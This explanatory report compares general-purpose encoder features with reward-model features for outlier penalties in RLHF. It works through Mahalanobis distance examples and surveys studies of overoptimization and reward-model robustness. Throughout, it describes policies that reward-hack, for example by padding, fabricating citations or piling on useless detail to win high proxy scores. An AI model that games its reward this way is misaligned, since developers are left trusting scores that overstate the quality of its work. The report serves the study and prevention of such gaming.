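# Which features should measure novelty for a reward model? General-purpose encoders and reward-model features compared

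## What is an outlier score for a reward model, and where does the choice of features enter?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use it in place of human judges because a training run produces too many responses for people to read. The estimate is least reliable on responses unlike those in the comparisons. Some methods therefore also compute an outlier score, which measures how far a response is from a set of familiar ones, and lower the reward as this score grows.

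To measure "how far", we first turn the text into a list of numbers, called its features. These can come from a general-purpose encoder, which is a pretrained language or embedding model not trained on preferences. They can also come from the reward model itself, which computes an internal vector before producing its score. The same response may look ordinary in one set of features and extreme in the other.

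### From comparisons to a score

Each training example for a reward model holds a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that an annotator chose and a response $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two scores to the probability of that choice:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

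Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 3 points has a loss of about 0.05, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 3 points has a loss of about 3.05. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it.

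Developers usually build the reward model out of an existing language model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the result as

$$r(x,y) = \phi^\top e(x,y)$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the last-layer embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $\phi$ is the reward head, a vector of $d$ weights. The head multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. Thousands of features go in and one number comes out, so two responses with very different embeddings can receive the same score. Nothing in the output tells the user how familiar the response was. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, stress this point: a scalar reward model with Bradley-Terry training supplies no measure of its own uncertainty.

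### How a policy comes to exploit the errors

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. They can train it by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. Or they can leave it unchanged, sample $n$ responses to each prompt, and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$ sampling). Both methods select for high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model has overrated it. The gap between score and true quality is the reward error. Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns high scores through such errors.

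Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what follows. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from its labels. As optimization against a proxy went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling the curve followed

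$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting policy's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value by $d = \alpha/\beta$. Reward overoptimization is the stretch beyond the peak, where the proxy's score goes on rising while true quality drops.

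Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would partly favor the noise, but true quality would keep rising. The drop must therefore come from a worse kind of error. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, expect the errors to be worst where the reward model had little training data. In one of their examples, a heavily optimized policy is asked about companies that give back to the community, and it responds by repeating phrases about quality, integrity and compliance. The response scores 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold reward model.

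The damage can be large even when the policy isn't trained. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and let a reward model choose among them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked at 17.3% but fell to 1.7% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5%.

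Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that optimization could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling work by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. This leaves considerable room for improvement from a method that recognises doubtful scores when they occur.

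### The distance and the penalty

The usual outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use it in a compressed latent space inside a reward model, but the formula is the same for any features:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of the response. The mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ come from the reference set, the responses that count as familiar. $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies there and which features rise and fall together. Its inverse discounts a deviation in a direction where familiar responses vary a lot and magnifies one in a direction where they hardly vary. The policy then trains on the penalised reward

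$$r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(z)$$

in which $\gamma$, a positive number that the user picks, sets how many points of reward each unit of distance costs.

Suppose there are just two features, the length of a response and the amount of detail in it, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In the reference set longer responses tend to be more detailed, with a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

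A padded response that is two standard deviations longer and two standard deviations less detailed than average has $z = (2,-2)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $(10,-10)$, whose dot product with $z$ is $20 + 20 = 40$, so the distance is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. A long response with detail to match, $z = (2,2)$, has a distance of only 2.1. Both are 2.8 from the mean in Euclidean distance. If the reward model gives both a score of 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the final scores are about −0.2 for the padded response and 1.9 for the detailed one.

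If we replace the two features with their sum, length plus detail, the padded response has the value $2 - 2 = 0$. This is exactly the reference mean, so its distance falls from 6.3 to 0 and it keeps all 3 points. The detailed response has the value 4, and with a variance of 3.6 its distance is still 2.1. The padded response now wins, even though the text, the reference set, the formula and $\gamma$ have not changed.

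Real networks show the same reversal. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used short film reviews, averaging 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), as the familiar texts and long ones, averaging 230 tokens, as the outliers. The two groups were clearly separated in the features of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. After further training (fine-tuning) on the short reviews to tell praise from criticism, the two groups almost coincided in the network's features. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on requests to a dialogue system. Kinds of request absent from the training data overlapped with familiar ones before fine-tuning and separated from them afterwards. These networks were classifiers, not reward models, but a reward model is also a pretrained network that has been trained further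 for one task.

### What the user has to choose

Besides the features, a user of the penalty has to settle on a reference set, a distance and a penalty strength.

There is evidence that the choice of features matters for reward models in particular. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including methods that read embeddings from a frozen network. It reports that these methods did much better when the network had already had preference training than when it was a generic language model. The comparison measured accuracy and confidence on a fixed benchmark, without any policy searching for errors, so it does not show which features would catch an exploit.

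Zhang and colleagues use the preference data as the reference set, which shows where the reward model had labels to learn from. Miao and colleagues use the starting policy's responses, which are easy to produce in any quantity. However, a response can be close to what the starting policy wrote and still lie outside the region where the reward model's predictions are valid. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy with a method that models this region. The KL penalty failed at fairly short distances from the starting policy, while the other method avoided overoptimization at longer ones.

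Other measures can replace Mahalanobis distance. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses and use its prediction error as the outlier score. Simpler measures can fail. Miao and colleagues tried Mahalanobis, Euclidean and cosine distance on one model's responses, and only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated those that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking. However, Mahalanobis distance requires inverting the matrix $\Sigma$, which has $d^2$ entries. If the reference set holds fewer than $d$ responses, $\Sigma$ has no inverse unless the user adds a small constant to its diagonal.

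The appropriate strength $\gamma$ depends on the other choices. For a normally distributed reference set, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages $d$, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions an ordinary response lies about 64 from the mean, and the padded response's 6.3 would be unusually close. A value of $\gamma$ tuned for one set of features therefore can't be used with another unless the user rescales the distances. Yu and colleagues standardised both the reward and the outlier score, then varied the weight on the outlier score. On the grade-school problems, with 512 candidates, accuracy was 71.2% with the reward alone, 76.0% at a weight of 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% with the outlier score alone. It is a little surprising that the outlier score alone beat the reward alone. This suggests that typical answers to these problems were usually correct, which will not hold for every task.

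### The two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a large distance on a response that the reward model has judged correctly. Suppose an unusual but excellent answer has a reward of 4 and a distance of 6, and a routine one has a reward of 2 and a distance of 1. Subtracting $\gamma = 0.5$ times the distance from each reward leaves the excellent answer with 1 and the routine one with 1.5, so the routine answer wins. Over a training run, such decisions keep the policy near its starting point, because an improved policy has to write things that the old one seldom wrote. Zhang and colleagues warn that penalising uncertainty too heavily keeps training from finding the right direction, and Yu and colleagues fault an earlier method for ruling out better responses that were only slightly unfamiliar.

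A miss is a small distance on a response that the reward model has overrated. The response keeps its reward, and optimization makes it more common. If one response in a thousand is an exploit that outscores everything else and escapes the penalty, a single sample will almost never contain it, but best-of-512 sampling will select one about 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning goes further because it raises the probability of whatever earned the reward. A low average miss rate is therefore little assurance when optimization can find the misses.

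### Why a distance and not several reward models

The better-known way to find doubtful scores is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. An ensemble measures uncertainty about the reward more directly than a distance does. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, it also needs more memory and compute, because every member must stay in memory and score every response during policy training. Some versions reduce these demands by sharing most of the network among the members.

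Ensembles also tend to be small, with 3 to 10 members in the work that Hahami and colleagues review, and a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%. Agreement among the members doesn't prove that a score is right either, because members with similar training can all overrate the same exploit.

A distance in reward-model features needs no second model, because the forward pass that computes the reward also produces the embedding. The user can invert $\Sigma$ in advance, which leaves about $d^2$ multiplications per response. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 17 million, compared with roughly 7 billion for each token that a 7-billion-parameter reward model reads. Under strong assumptions, a closely related quantity also bounds the reward error. Features from a general-purpose encoder require a second network, though it can be far smaller than the reward model.

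### Scoring the detectors

Studies of outlier detection mostly report two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random outlier above a random familiar input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FAR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. This report uses that definition, which is Chen and colleagues'. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) instead defines FAR95 as the share of familiar inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

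Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in FAR95. If a detector places 80% of outliers far outside the reference set and cannot distinguish the other 20% from familiar inputs, its AUROC is 90% and its FAR95 is 19%. If another detector shifts all outliers outward by the same moderate amount, with normally distributed scores, its FAR95 is about 43% at the same AUROC. The first has the lower FAR95, but a policy that discovers the undetectable 20% can keep producing them without penalty for the rest of training. Both metrics also depend on which inputs were labelled as outliers beforehand. A detector could score perfectly by detecting a change of dialect that has no effect on the reward model.

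## Which kinds of novelty make a reward wrong?

Penalizing unfamiliar responses is useful only if the reward model makes larger errors on them. We therefore have to distinguish kinds of novelty by the reward model's errors, not by how strange the text looks.

### Defining novelty by the error

Let $r$ be the score of a response and $q$ its true quality on the same scale. The reward error is

$$e = r - q$$

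Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so we can choose it so that the error $e$ averages zero over the reference set. Reward-relevant novelty is unfamiliarity that makes $e$ larger in magnitude than it usually is on the reference set. Nuisance novelty is unfamiliarity that doesn't affect the score's accuracy.

Novelty can change a response's quality and still be nuisance novelty if the score changes to match. Suppose an explanation of photosynthesis has a quality of 3 and a score of 3, and the policy rewrites it as a sea shanty, which makes it less clear and lowers its quality to 2. If the score also falls to 2, the shanty is nuisance novelty. If the score stays at 3 or drops to 0, the novelty is reward-relevant. A score of 3 overrates the shanty and encourages the policy to write more of them. A score of 0 underrates it, and a penalty on novelty would make that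 error larger.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, draw the same line for deployed models in general. Statisticians usually classify a shift by which part of the data has changed, but this doesn't tell an operator whether to step in, because many shifts leave performance intact. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore count a shift as harmful only if

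$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon$$

where $R_S$ is the model's average loss on familiar data, $R_T$ is its average loss on the new data, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the user picks. We can take the size of the reward error as the loss. With a reference average of 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.2, a new style with an average error of 0.9 is harmless, and a new topic with an average error of 1.5 is not. Their test needs true labels for at least some of the new data, which a penalty lacks during training. An average can also hide a rare exploit that optimization would find, so a penalty needs a verdict on each response.

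Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give such a definition for image classifiers. They define a classifier's scope as the inputs it labels correctly, and they want a monitor to flag everything else. This differs from outlier detection because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. They simulated a perfect outlier detector by using the known origin of each image. Even when the outliers came from unseen classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median experiment, because those errors were on familiar images. Reward models also make mistakes on their reference sets, which a perfect outlier detector would miss.

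The choice of reference set can help a little. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images from the set that defined "familiar", one monitor detected 77% of errors instead of 75%, with no loss of precision. The equivalent for a reward model would be to leave out the comparisons it ranks wrongly.

Averly and Chao (2023) give much the same definition in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* and emphasise that it depends on the model. A classifier should accept sketches of familiar objects if it labels them correctly and reject them if it doesn't. Similarly, a poem can be nuisance novelty for one reward model and reward-relevant novelty for another.

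*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) describes a way to look for harmful shifts in tabular data without labels for the new data. The method briefly retrains the last part of a classifier to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a few labelled familiar examples. It raises an alarm if the retrained classifier does unusually well on the familiar examples, because contradicting sound predictions would have reduced its accuracy there more. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat existing detectors on harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. But it evaluates whole batches, and a reward penalty needs a number for each response.

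### Semantic and covariate shift

Most research on outliers uses an older distinction between covariate shift and semantic shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that does not change the relation between input and label, and semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training. In animal photographs, a night shot of a kind of animal seen in training would be covariate shift, and a shot of a kind not seen in training would be semantic shift.

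Arora, Huang and He carried the distinction over to text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They split the features of a text $x$ into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on its label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't:

$$p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x)), \qquad p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$$

In a review, words such as "best" and "beautifully" are semantic because they show whether the reviewer was pleased. The words "movie" and "book" are background, so replacing film reviews with book reviews is a background shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a system that only books flights is a semantic shift.

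They also simulated the distinction with two classes of normally distributed points that differ only in their semantic features. The best possible classifier gives every background feature a weight of zero, so a background shift of any size leaves its confidence unchanged. This is harmless in the simulation because background features carry no information about the label. A trained reward head, however, is not optimal and can give zero weight to something people care about.

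On real text, background shift was sometimes harmful. A classifier trained on short film reviews to recognise praise was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on business reviews than on its own test set. But a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another lost 12.2 points of accuracy on sentence pairs from other genres and 22.6 points on pairs from a third dataset. Arora and colleagues used perplexity, which is high for texts that a language model considers improbable, as an outlier score. Its AUROC was 98.7% for the harmless shift to business reviews, and 96.7% and 94.6% for the two harmful shifts. The score detected unfamiliar text very well but did not indicate which unfamiliar text would cause errors.

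Out-of-distribution detectors for images have a similar weakness. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction stayed the same, but two recent detectors ranked the zoomed picture as much more of an outlier than the original. Over larger sets of images, detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes at a similar visual distance from the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise reports that methods meant to find semantic shift have mostly relied on covariate shift.

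The word "nuisance" comes from related research, where it has a different meaning. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a nuisance as a variable whose relation to the label changes from one setting to another. Photographs of cows usually show grass and photographs of penguins usually show snow, so a classifier can learn to recognize the ground instead of the animal and then fail on a cow in the snow. Arora and colleagues' background features are unrelated to the label, but a nuisance in this sense is related to it during training, which is how it misleads the model. If a reward model has learned to favor long responses, length is a nuisance in Puli and colleagues' sense, but extreme length is still reward-relevant novelty because it makes the score wrong.

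*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that nuisances cannot, in general, be identified from the training data. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings in which a single predictor is 90% accurate everywhere, but the algorithm, trained on data from only one setting, does no better than chance in some other setting. The proof uses two families that share one setting. Data from the shared setting fit both families equally well, but any model that beats chance throughout one family does worse than chance somewhere in the other.

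Preference data can be ambiguous. Suppose that in every comparison the chosen response has both accurate citations and a sober style, and the rejected response has neither. A developer can't tell from these comparisons which property the annotators valued, and needs further evidence, such as comparisons in which only one property varies.

### Where the analogy with classes strains

A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" must be wrong about a frog. No kind of novelty guarantees an error for a reward model. It outputs a single number, and every response has some quality on that scale, so even a response on an entirely new topic can receive the right score. Reward models therefore have no equivalent of semantic shift in the strict sense, where an input's true class is not among the model's labels.

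Even when an input belongs to a new class, it is not always clear that the classifier's answer is wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class, but if the classifier has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is reasonable to put the cat with the dogs. Covariate shift can also cause errors. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent, and gives night-time as an example where the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop.

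Quality is also a matter of degree, and so is the damage that novelty does. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the same photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the brightness became harmful. A reward model's error on a single input is a matter of degree too, since an error of 0.3 may not matter and an error of 5 will. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) defines a shift as harmful if it makes the distribution of errors worse, whichever part of the data has moved. This definition suits reward models better because it works for continuous errors and needs no classes.

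Whether a feature matters also depends on the prompt. Bullet points hardly matter in an answer about the causes of a war, but they matter a lot if the user has asked for continuous prose. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by dividing an answer's attributes into causal and spurious ones. Causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine the answer's quality for a given question. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, only correlate with quality in the data.

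Finally, Arora and colleagues assume that semantic and background features are independent, but properties of a response seldom are. Longer responses, for example, tend to contain more detail. A single feature inside a network may also mix a property that matters with one that doesn't. In an example from Puli, Zhang and colleagues, one feature is in effect the label plus the nuisance, and another is the label minus the nuisance. Adding them cancels the nuisance, but deleting either one loses information about the label. Real features may need to be recombined before anyone can sort them into relevant and irrelevant.

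### Two questions about each property

Talk of semantic and background features conflates whether a property matters to true quality with whether the reward head uses it. To test both, we would change only that property, then ask people whether the response had become better or worse and check whether the score had moved. A property can be visible in the features without the head using it, because very different embeddings can receive the same score.

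The answers give four cases.

| Property | Does it matter to quality? | Does the head use it? | What an extreme value does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | Yes | Yes | Score and quality move together while the learned relation holds |
| Fabricated citations | Yes | No | Quality falls and the score stays |
| Length without content | No | Yes | The score moves and quality stays |
| Harmless formatting | No | No | Neither moves |

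Of these properties, only formatting is purely nuisance novelty, because it doesn't matter to quality and the head doesn't use it. Length doesn't matter to quality either, but the head uses it, so checking only whether a property matters to quality would wrongly class length as harmless. Checking only whether the head uses a property would make the same mistake with fabricated citations, which matter to quality but which the head doesn't use. Useful detail matters to quality and the head uses it, but the head may still misjudge amounts of detail that the training data never contained.

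In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) identified both mismatches in image classifiers. The networks were too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to many relevant ones. They attribute this partly to the standard training loss, which does not require a network to use every relevant feature. A network can also discard a property before the last layer, and then no distance between its final features can detect a change in that property. A reward model has the first mismatch when it scores responses higher for being longer, and the second when it does not lower the score for fabrication.

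*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop the reward head from using irrelevant properties. The method splits the reward model's embedding into two parts and lets the reward head read only one. A second head tries to predict the preferences from the other part, and training changes the embedding to make this prediction fail. Properties such as length are supposed to end up in the part that the reward head can't read.

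Srivastava and colleagues address both mismatches by changing the training data. A language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one causal attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward the differences between the answers on their own. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%. However, the list of causal attributes comes from a language model, so the method doesn't directly train the reward model on attributes missing from that list.

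### Three responses worked through

A small example shows how the choice of features changes which responses look novel. Let every response have three independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set. The head reads $u$, the amount of detail. It ignores $s$, the style, and $k$, the accuracy of the citations. The score and the true quality are

$$r = u, \qquad q = \min(u, 2) + k$$

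More detail improves a response up to $u = 2$ and adds nothing after that. Only 2.3% of the reference responses have more detail than this, so the comparisons contain little evidence that its value runs out. Subtracting quality from score gives

$$e = \max(u - 2,\, 0) - k$$

The error grows when detail exceeds what is useful and when citations get worse. The formula does not include style. Across the reference set, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1, nearly all of it due to $k$.

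Response A, an ordinary explanation in rhyming couplets, has $(u,s,k) = (0, 8, 0)$. Response B, a detailed literature review in a standard style with invented citations, has $(2, 0, -6)$. Response C, which gives far more detail than a reader can use, has $(6, 0, 0)$. Since the features are independent with variance 1, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. For B it is $\sqrt{4 + 0 + 36} \approx 6.3$.

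| Response | Score | True quality | Reward error | Distance in all three features | Distance in $u$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rhyming couplets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B, invented citations | 2 | −4 | 6 | 6.3 | 2 |
| C, excessive detail | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The three-feature space, which stands in for a general-purpose encoder, ranks A as the most novel even though A's score is exactly right. The feature $u$, which stands in for the reward model's features, correctly places A at the center and C far away. But it gives B, which has the largest error of the three, a distance of only 2, and about one in 22 reference responses is at least that far from the center.

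Changing the penalty strength $\gamma$ does not produce the correct order by true quality, which is C, A, B. With all three features, the penalised rewards of A and B are $-8\gamma$ and $2 - 6.3\gamma$, so B beats A for every positive $\gamma$, and a stronger penalty widens the gap. With $u$ alone, the rewards of A, B and C are $0$, $2 - 2\gamma$ and $6 - 6\gamma$. The fabricated review (B) still beats the couplets (A) when $\gamma < 1$. When $\gamma > 1$, the couplets rank first, but C falls to last place.

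If we measured distance in $u$ and $k$ and left out $s$, the distances would be 0, 6.3 and 6. These follow the errors closely, and any $\gamma$ between 0.32 and 1 would put the responses in the right order. But to choose these features, we would have to know that citations matter and rhyme doesn't, and *Nuisances via Negativa* shows that we may not be able to learn this from the training data.

These features still leave two problems. First, a response with unusually good citations, $(2, 0, 6)$, has a quality of 8 and a score of 2, but it loses as many points as B because it is equally far from the mean and a distance has no sign. Second, for responses that differ from the mean only in $u$, the penalised reward is $(1-\gamma)u$, which keeps rising with $u$ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a response with $u = 20$ would receive 10 points for a quality of 2. A penalty on the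 squared distance would stop this continued rise, since $u - \gamma u^2$ peaks at $u = 1/(2\gamma)$.

The example has only one style feature, which favors the general-purpose encoder. Srivastava and colleagues assume that spurious attributes far outnumber causal ones. With 1,000 independent style features, reference responses have an average squared distance of 1,002, with a standard deviation of about 45. A version of B in ordinary style would average 1,040, less than one standard deviation higher. The encoder still captures the invented citations, but their effect on the distance is small compared with the normal variation among reference responses.

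### How optimization reaches B and C

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse how a response like B can arise. In their model, people care about several attributes that all draw on a limited resource, but the optimizer's objective includes only some of them. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could lower it further and use the freed resource to increase an included attribute. Their example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the system optimizes only the first two, total value rises for a while and then declines.

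For a language model, the scarce resource might be response length or the policy's effort. If checking a source uses up room that could hold more detail, dropping the check raises $u$ and lowers $k$. Without such a trade-off, the score rewards neither fabrication nor accuracy.

Response C needs a different explanation, because the head does read detail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to objectives that include every attribute people value, and finds conditions under which optimizing them still ends in catastrophe because of how they value those attributes. C is a mild case, since its surplus detail is useless but not harmful. If quality fell by one point for each unit of detail beyond 2, C would have a quality of −2 and an error of 8, and it would still receive the highest score of the three.

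The example also treats the features as independent, which they may not be in a training run. If a policy learned to invent citations and also to format them oddly, B would have a large $s$ as well as a low $k$. A distance that included style would then detect B for as long as the policy kept the odd formatting.

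## Is unfamiliar style or topic harmless to a reward model?

The rhyming couplets in the worked example were harmless because style did not affect the reward head's output. The case against general-purpose encoders assumes that real reward models are nearly as insensitive to style and topic, so that an encoder raises a false alarm whenever it reacts to an unusual style or topic. Researchers have tested this assumption by rewriting responses without changing their meaning, and by giving reward models prompts and responses unlike their training data. It holds for some changes and some reward models, but it often fails.

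### Rewording both responses

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways meant to preserve their meaning, or at least which response is better. They then measured how often ten leading reward models of late 2024 still gave the better response the higher score. These are the percentages for four of the models, before and after each change:

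| Change | Skywork 8B | URM 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks at each end | 91 → 92 | 87 → 86 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 |
| Keyboard typos | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 |
| Swapped answer formats | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 |

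Ordinary-looking text sometimes did more harm than strange-looking text. The quotation marks made almost no difference, whereas paraphrases in ordinary English caused losses of 8 to 16 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so part of that loss may come from changes in meaning. Changes in meaning can't explain the losses from look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e", because a human reader sees the same text.

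In RewardBench's math problems (last row), the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork 8B's score dropped by more than 20 points, while InternLM2's did not drop.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Most of these tests change both responses in the same way, so they miss any effect on the score that the two responses share. Suppose a good response scores 3, a poor one scores 2, and an unfamiliar style lowers every score by 1.5. If both responses use that style, the good one still wins, 1.5 to 0.5, so ranking accuracy doesn't change. But if the policy writes only the good response in the unfamiliar style, the poor one wins, 2 to 1.5, and a penalty on unfamiliar style would increase the poor response's lead.

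Accuracy can miss an effect shared by both responses in a pair, as comments in computer code show. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in a pair, Skywork 8B's accuracy stayed at 93%. When they put "# bad" in the correct program and "# good" in the incorrect one, accuracy fell to 22%. They also report that some changes had little effect on accuracy but shifted the scores a great deal.

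Dialect is a less artificial example. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) converted RewardBench pairs into African American Language, a variety of English, using rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 reward models ranked the converted pairs less accurately, by 4 points on average, though the drop was statistically significant for only 12 of them. RM-Mistral-7B lost only 2 points, but it had the strongest tendency of the 17 to score a response lower after conversion (effect size 1.03, large by the usual conventions). On a separate collection of short texts by human writers, however, nine of the models scored the African American Language version significantly higher.

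### Length and formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of responses that can differ in style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response is written in concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown versions. "Easy" accuracy is the average over pairings in which the correct response has the more elaborate style. "Normal" accuracy covers pairings in the same style, and "Hard" accuracy covers those in which the incorrect response is more elaborate. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out, a reward model that relied on substance would score highly on all three.

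| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, 40M version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first Skywork model scored below chance when the incorrect response was the more elaborate one, while SOLAR showed the opposite tendency. The lower three rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which emphasizes the quality of the preference data more than the strength of the underlying language model. On this test, style does almost no harm to the best of these models.

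Long answers and Markdown are familiar to a reward model, so these figures show whether the head uses style, not what happens when a style is new. The figures still matter for novelty because a head that uses length can give wrong scores to answers of extreme length, as in the four-case table.

The direction of the error can also differ between reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. They lengthened correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 and compared both versions with an incorrect solution of ordinary length. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, performed at chance when the correct solution was of ordinary length but usually chose it when it was lengthened. Several newer models became less likely to choose the correct solution when it was longer.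 Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A penalty on unusual length would therefore reduce the older model's error and increase the newer models' error, even if the text and its distance were identical.

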